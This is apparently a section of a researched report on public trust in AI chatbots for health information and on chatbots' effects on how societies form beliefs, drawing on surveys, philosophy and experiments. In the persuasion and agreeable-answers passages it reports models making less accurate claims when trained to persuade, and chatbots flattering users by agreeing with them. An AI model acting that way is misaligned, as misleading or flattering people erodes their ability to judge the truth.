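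*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts who answer monthly questions about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The panel is the most obvious place for a proper forecast of trust in chatbots. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers its tenth round, on deaths from disease, lifespans, wealth and happiness. A question such as "What share of American adults will tell KFF in 2028 that they trust AI for health information?" would suit the panel because it has a definite answer and a date.

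### What would show a change soonest?

The most useful measurement would be a repeated survey question that has people rate chatbots and doctors on the same scale. The National Cancer Institute's *Health Information National Trends Survey* nearly does this. Its 2026 questionnaire asks how much people trust AI tools, excluding AI summaries in search results, "to provide you with accurate health information". A separate question asks how much they would trust information about cancer from a doctor, scientists or government health agencies. The first question is about health in general and the second is about cancer, but adding "an AI tool" to the list of cancer sources would fix that mismatch.

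The drawback is that the first comparison is unlikely before 2028. This round ran from January to April 2026, and the survey now takes place every two years, according to the National Cancer Institute's *HINTS Factsheet 2026* (2026). The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people about both family doctors and chatbots every other month, so it could detect a large shift much sooner, but its samples are too small to detect a slight one.

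To measure reliance, pollsters should ask what people did before acting on a chatbot's answer. The cancer agency asks in its survey whether people *would* consult a provider or check other sources first, which measures what they intend to do. In May 2026, KFF asked people who use social media for health how often they check what they see, and only 36% said they followed up with a doctor every time or most of the time. Asking AI users the same question every year would show whether they were checking less.

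Pollsters could also ask users when they started using AI for health. If those who began in the past year trust it much less than those who began in 2023, the projection of 48% is too high. This would take one extra question and no waiting, but the comparison would leave out people who started early and then gave up.

Even with good questions, a gradual change in trust will take time to detect. A rise from 33% to 48% while use doubles would be three to six points a year, and two KFF polls a year apart might not be enough to distinguish that from chance. A sudden loss of trust, such as a 15-point fall among users, would be clear from one KFF poll to the next, even with only about 400 users in each.

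## What could this do to how a society forms its beliefs?

Chatbots could leave most individuals better informed and still make society slower to notice its mistakes. Experiments show that talking with an AI can lead people to give up false beliefs or adopt new ones. The evidence for slower effects, such as people no longer publishing what they know, comes mainly from website activity and mathematical models.

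### Why people have to believe experts they can't check

People can check only a small part of what they believe. A patient whose doctor says his kidneys are failing can't interpret the blood test himself. If a second doctor disagrees, the patient would need medical training to weigh their evidence. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone in this position can sensibly choose whom to believe.

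Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts. A patient whose two doctors disagree can watch how each handles the other's objections, ask which one other doctors agree with, compare the pair's qualifications, find out whether either has something to gain, and learn how often each has been right.

Goldman thinks track records may be the most useful, because some expert claims become easy to check later. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns some trust even from people who can't follow the calculations.

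An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by non-profits, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that the usual ways of judging a source mostly fail with chatbots. A person who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language and the knowledge together, but a chatbot can write that way whether or not its claims are true.

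Testing a chatbot on something you already know doesn't help much in judging its answers on other topics. Magnus found that ChatGPT could be good on a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and wrong about a related thesis that only a handful of papers mention. His examples come from 2023, and newer chatbots make fewer such mistakes, but readers have less reason to suspect a bad answer when most answers are good. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "Epistemia" for the resulting condition, in which plausible wording makes people feel they know something without doing the work of judging it.

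Magnus also doubts that anyone can give a useful error rate for chatbots, since products differ and companies keep changing them. He is right about chatbots as a group, but an audit can measure one product's error rate on one subject at one date, as the tests of voting answers did. That is more than most patients know about their doctor, although the result may no longer hold after the next update.

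### Can an AI be an authority?

Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever defer to an AI as they defer to an expert. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Hauswald's (2025) view that an AI can be an authority in a functional sense. On this view, users relate to it much as they do to a human expert, because it has knowledge they lack and they can't follow how it reaches its answers. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also argue that AI can be a source of authority, and add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" needn't be separate categories.

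Others think authority requires more than accuracy. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. Sparrow (2025) argues in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's statement can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. On this view, a patient has more reason to believe an AI's answer when a clinic accepts responsibility for it than when the same answer comes from a company that tells users not to rely on its chatbot for medical advice.

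Whoever is right, a patient still has to decide how much weight to give the AI's answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two policies. Under the first, called preemption, people set their own reasons aside and accept the answer of an AI that is more reliable than they are. The argument for this is that if the AI is right 90% of the time and you are right 60% of the time, you will usually be wrong when you overrule it on a hunch.

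Lange prefers the second policy, under which people add the AI's verdict to their own reasons. They would still normally defer, but would hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- an equally reliable source disagrees;
- they know something relevant that the AI probably didn't consider.

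The last of these is the easiest to apply. For example, a woman who had a bad reaction to penicillin as a child knows something that a chatbot doesn't unless she tells it. Spotting repeated errors is much harder. Participants in experiments did badly at picking out wrong answers, and Lange accepts that the policy is hard to follow in practice.

The choice between these policies also affects other people. If everybody sets aside their own reasons and defers to the same AI, they all make the same mistakes.

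### When everyone asks the same source

Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, their majority will be right about 98% of the time, because it takes at least 51 separate mistakes to produce a wrong majority. This is an example of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Now suppose they all ask one AI that is right 90% of the time, and believe it. Each person does much better, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%.

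The table shows some cases between these two.

| How the 101 people decide | Average person right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| All judge independently | 60% | 98% |
| 10 believe the AI, 91 judge independently | 63% | 98% |
| 20 believe the AI, 81 judge independently | 66% | 93% |
| 30 believe the AI, 71 judge independently | 69% | 90% |
| All believe the same AI | 90% | 90% |
| All believe an AI, split evenly among three whose errors are unrelated | 90% | 97% |
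| All ask the same AI, and each has a 40% chance of catching an error | 94% | 90% |
| All ask the same AI, and each has a 60% chance of catching an error | 96% | Almost 100% |

If 30 of the 101 people believe the AI, the majority is only as accurate as the AI. The other 71 split about 43 to 28 in favour of the right answer. When the AI is wrong, 30 votes for its answer easily overturn that lead of about 15, though 10 usually would not.

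The last two rows assume that people catch errors independently, find the right answer when they do, and never reject a correct one. Checking corrects the majority's belief only if more than half of the people would catch the error. Otherwise, it mainly helps the people who check.

Real users fall between the extremes because they don't all ask about the same things, use the same product or believe every answer. Only a tenth of the public uses chatbots for news each week, so most people are still in the upper rows of the table on that subject. They may move down it faster than we would expect from the figures for chatbot use, because AI summaries show the same kind of answer to people who never chose to use a chatbot.

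Consulting several chatbots helps only if their errors differ, and their errors are often related. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Magnus says that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, which would be too pessimistic if their errors were unrelated.

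The example overstates how independent people's beliefs used to be, though, since many people read the same newspaper or clicked the same top result on Google. It also assumes that people do better than chance by themselves. If each had only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because of a popular myth, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and believing the AI would raise that to 90%. Relying on the same AI therefore helps most on questions the public tends to get wrong, and does the most harm where people's separate judgments already combine into a good answer.

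Counting votes also leaves out the effect of disagreement. When 101 people judge independently, about 40 of them get the answer wrong, and arguing with them gives the others a reason to recheck their own answers. If everyone has accepted the same wrong answer, no one objects, so no one has that reason to recheck it.

Agreement also becomes weaker evidence when people share a source. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that a thousand followers agree with him gives an outsider no more reason to believe him than his own word did. In general, if X already believes a claim, finding out that Y believes it too multiplies the odds that it is true by:

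P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

Someone who copies a source repeats its answer whether it is right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't change the odds that the answer is right. If you have no idea about a yes-or-no question and a chatbot that is right 90% of the time answers yes, you should be 90% confident that the answer is yes. A friend who got her yes from the same chatbot shouldn't change that, but a friend who reached yes on her own should raise your confidence to about 93%, even if she is right only 60% of the time on such questions.

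Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't always true. A plausible exception is a friend who chose that chatbot because it had been right about many things she could check. Her choice is then some evidence that the chatbot is reliable. But people mostly say they use chatbots for their speed.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI could improve public beliefs. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and was still lower two months later. Ordinary fact-checks usually have modest effects, and people often keep reasoning from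 a false claim after somebody has corrected it.

The effect seems to come mostly from evidence. Rani and colleagues describe a follow-up in which it disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence. Another follow-up, Boissin and colleagues' *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), found that the conversations worked about equally well whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

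An AI can therefore change people's minds even if they don't see it as especially neutral. Its advantage is probably that it can give a relevant reply to almost any argument. For example, someone who thinks the moon landings were faked may ask about the shadows in a particular photograph, a question few of their friends could answer.

AI fact-checking has had less encouraging results. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines that it had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones when it was unsure. In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, people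 judged news more accurately while they had an AI's help but were no better at judging it alone afterward.

*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* extends Alfred Moore's theory of the democratic value of expertise to the intermediaries who pass on scientific information, because Moore largely leaves out how it reaches the public. The shared-error example suggests one reason to want several such intermediaries. Three rival fact-checkers who are each a little less accurate than an AI can be more reliable together than the AI, provided they don't copy one another.

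It is also uncertain how many people these conversations would reach outside an experiment. Costello's participants had agreed to take part and were paid. At home, a believer could close the chat after the first objection, or ask the chatbot for the best arguments for their own side.

### Talking people into a political view

The ability to answer people's arguments is just as useful to someone who wants to mislead them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it considerably more persuasive, and so did telling it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring the message to the individual added little. The methods that most increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

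*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes similar experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about ten points. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for candidates on the right.

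A four-point shift in how people rate a candidate changes the vote by much less than four points, since most people who warm slightly to a candidate still vote for the other one. A campaign would also have to get voters to talk to its chatbot for several minutes, whereas an advertisement reaches people who are there to watch something else. The larger risk may be bias in a chatbot that people already use for other things, because that chatbot already has an audience.

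The hopeful and worrying experiments are compatible, and they differ mainly on whether the truth has an advantage. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues described earlier, it had a clear advantage only among people who were already confident in their answers. So on unfamiliar subjects, what people come to believe depends heavily on how the company or campaign instructs and trains the model.

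### Agreeable answers and similar ideas

A chatbot can affect public opinion even if nobody intends it to persuade. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, found that people researching a controversial topic asked more one-sided questions with a conversational AI than with an ordinary search engine. Their questions were even more one-sided when the AI shared their opinion.

Flattery would have the opposite effect from shared error. If a chatbot agreed with whatever each of the 101 people already thought, the average person would still be right 60% of the time and the majority 98%. But the 40 or so people who were wrong would be surer of themselves and harder to correct. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the question. Chatbots usually give everyone the same boiling point for water, but two people who describe the same quarrel from opposite sides could both end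 up believing they were right.

AI can also make people's ideas more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, let some writers see story ideas from an AI before they wrote a very short story. Readers rated these stories as better on average, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories were also more similar. As in the shared-error example, individuals gained something, but here the group lost variety. A handful of similar stories does no harm, but if the same thing happened to research proposals, scientists might leave a promising, unusual explanation untested.

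### What if people stop writing things down?

A chatbot's knowledge comes largely from people who published what they knew. When someone asks a programming question on a public forum, thousands of others can find the answer. If they ask a chatbot instead, they may get the answer sooner, but nobody else benefits from it.

This has already happened on Stack Overflow, the best-known forum for programmers. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar forums in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared it with Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time, so a general loss of interest in forums is an unlikely explanation. Stack Overflow lost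 useful material as well as simple or repeated questions.

The published evidence on Wikipedia is more about readers than editors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed AI answers in search and young people's preference for social video. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer volunteer editors, since people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it, but the page-view figures don't show that this has happened.

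Publishers lose readers and money when AI summaries reduce clicks to their sites, as they did in the experiment by Agarwal and Sen. Google searches sent about a third fewer visitors to news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics firm Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute published in January 2026. Changes in Google's rankings and in readers' habits may also have contributed. When a newspaper can't pay a reporter to attend council meetings, chatbots also lack information about what the council decided.

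In *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025), Peterson models people who can learn either from the full range of human knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that mostly reproduces common views. In the model, the public gradually loses knowledge of rare ideas. In one version, a 20% discount on learning from the AI left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than they were with no discount.

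*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which people who make an effort to solve their own problems also add a little to what everybody knows. Good AI advice replaces some of that effort. If the advice becomes accurate enough, and people cut back their effort enough in response, general knowledge can eventually disappear even though each person still gets good advice about their own situation. In this model, a more accurate AI can therefore leave everyone worse off in the long run.

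These models show only that a collapse is possible under certain assumptions. The 2.3 figure depends on numbers that Peterson chose for illustration. His model also allows for people noticing that rare knowledge has become valuable and paying for it, which limits the damage. And AI can now do some of the work of discovery. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect future systems to act as scientists, journalists and archivists with little human input. That would weaken the assumption that all new knowledge comes from people. This applies more to mathematics than to local news, where someone still has to attend events or answer the phone.

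More AI-written material could also make shared errors harder to notice. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. A reader who finds the same claim in three articles may take that as confirmation, even if one model wrote all three. Marchal and colleagues recommend technical records of where information came from, which would help with this problem, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to think without AI. They work for Google, which is relevant under Goldman's test of interests because Google's summaries have reduced traffic to the sites that produce much of the original material.

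### Do chatbots spread vaccine myths?

In May 2026, KFF asked Americans about the false claim that vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) have been proven to cause autism. Among adults who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% said it was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never did. This difference alone does not show that chatbots are spreading the myth.

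The gap is probably real. Weekly users made up a fifth of the 2,480 adults surveyed, so a difference of 15 points is more than chance would usually produce. It also remained when KFF controlled for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and party. But the survey didn't record what the chatbots had told people or what people believed before they asked. Some people may have asked a chatbot about vaccines because they had already read that vaccines cause autism.

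Not having a trusted doctor could lead people to use chatbots and to believe health myths. KFF found that 16% of adults had no health care provider they trusted to answer their questions, and these people were more likely to believe vaccine myths. For example, 46% of them thought it true or probably true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of those with a trusted provider. KFF has also found that some people turn to AI because they have trouble getting or affording care.

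Social media is another possible explanation, since some people use both it and AI for health information. The gap for social media was larger, with 37% of weekly users and 16% of non-users believing the MMR myth. KFF doesn't list social media use among the factors it controlled for in its AI analysis. Still, overlap is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If AI had no effect and everyone used social media either weekly or not at all, then for 35% of weekly AI users to believe the myth, about 90% of them would have to use social media weekly.

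Trends over time also don't show whether using AI for health makes people more likely to believe the false MMR claim. According to KFF, 65% of adults had heard the claim in 2023 and 66% had in 2026, and belief in it changed little while the use of AI for health grew. But KFF also found that the share of adults using AI for health at least monthly rose by only 12 points between June 2024 and May 2026. Even if such use made people 15 points more likely to believe the claim, belief among all adults would have risen by about two points, which is too little for the poll to detect.

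The results for other myths give slightly more reason to doubt that chatbots are to blame. Weekly AI users were also more likely to believe that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA, yet the share of all adults who called this "definitely false" rose from 24% in April 2025 to 31% in May 2026. For the claim about deaths from COVID-19 vaccines, that share fell from 47% in June 2023 to 39%, but this is the only one of the four myths for which KFF reports no link with AI use.

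Researchers could get a clearer answer by asking people about the myth, having a random half discuss vaccines with an ordinary chatbot for a month, and then asking everyone again. The conspiracy experiments suggest that belief would fall, at least if the chatbot offered evidence against the claim. It might not fall among people who ask leading questions of a chatbot that tends to agree with them.

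### Which of these effects depend on trust?

Only some of these effects require people to trust chatbots. The table gives a rough judgement for each, based on the experiments above and in earlier sections.

| Effect | How much it depends on stated trust | Is use enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Partly, since wary people may check more, but many rely on answers they say they doubt | No, people also have to accept the answer |
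| Debunking and persuasion | Little, since naming a human or an AI as the source made hardly any difference | Nearly, if people take part in the conversation |
| Reinforcing what users already think | Unclear | Perhaps, if the chatbot tends to agree |
| More similar ideas | Hardly at all, since a writer can borrow an idea without trusting its source | Yes |
| Fewer public questions and website visits | Hardly at all | Yes |

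Forums and newspapers could keep shrinking even in a country where most people tell pollsters that they don't trust AI. A publisher loses a visit when someone reads an AI summary without clicking through, whether they believe the summary or doubt it but are too busy to check. Stack Overflow likewise loses a question when a programmer asks a chatbot instead, even if the programmer tests every line of the chatbot's code.

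Better-calibrated trust would reduce shared errors, because people would check the answers most likely to be wrong. It would do much less to increase the supply of new knowledge, and could reduce it. If people knew exactly which questions a chatbot answered reliably, they would have less reason to visit other sources for those questions, including the sources the chatbot learned from.
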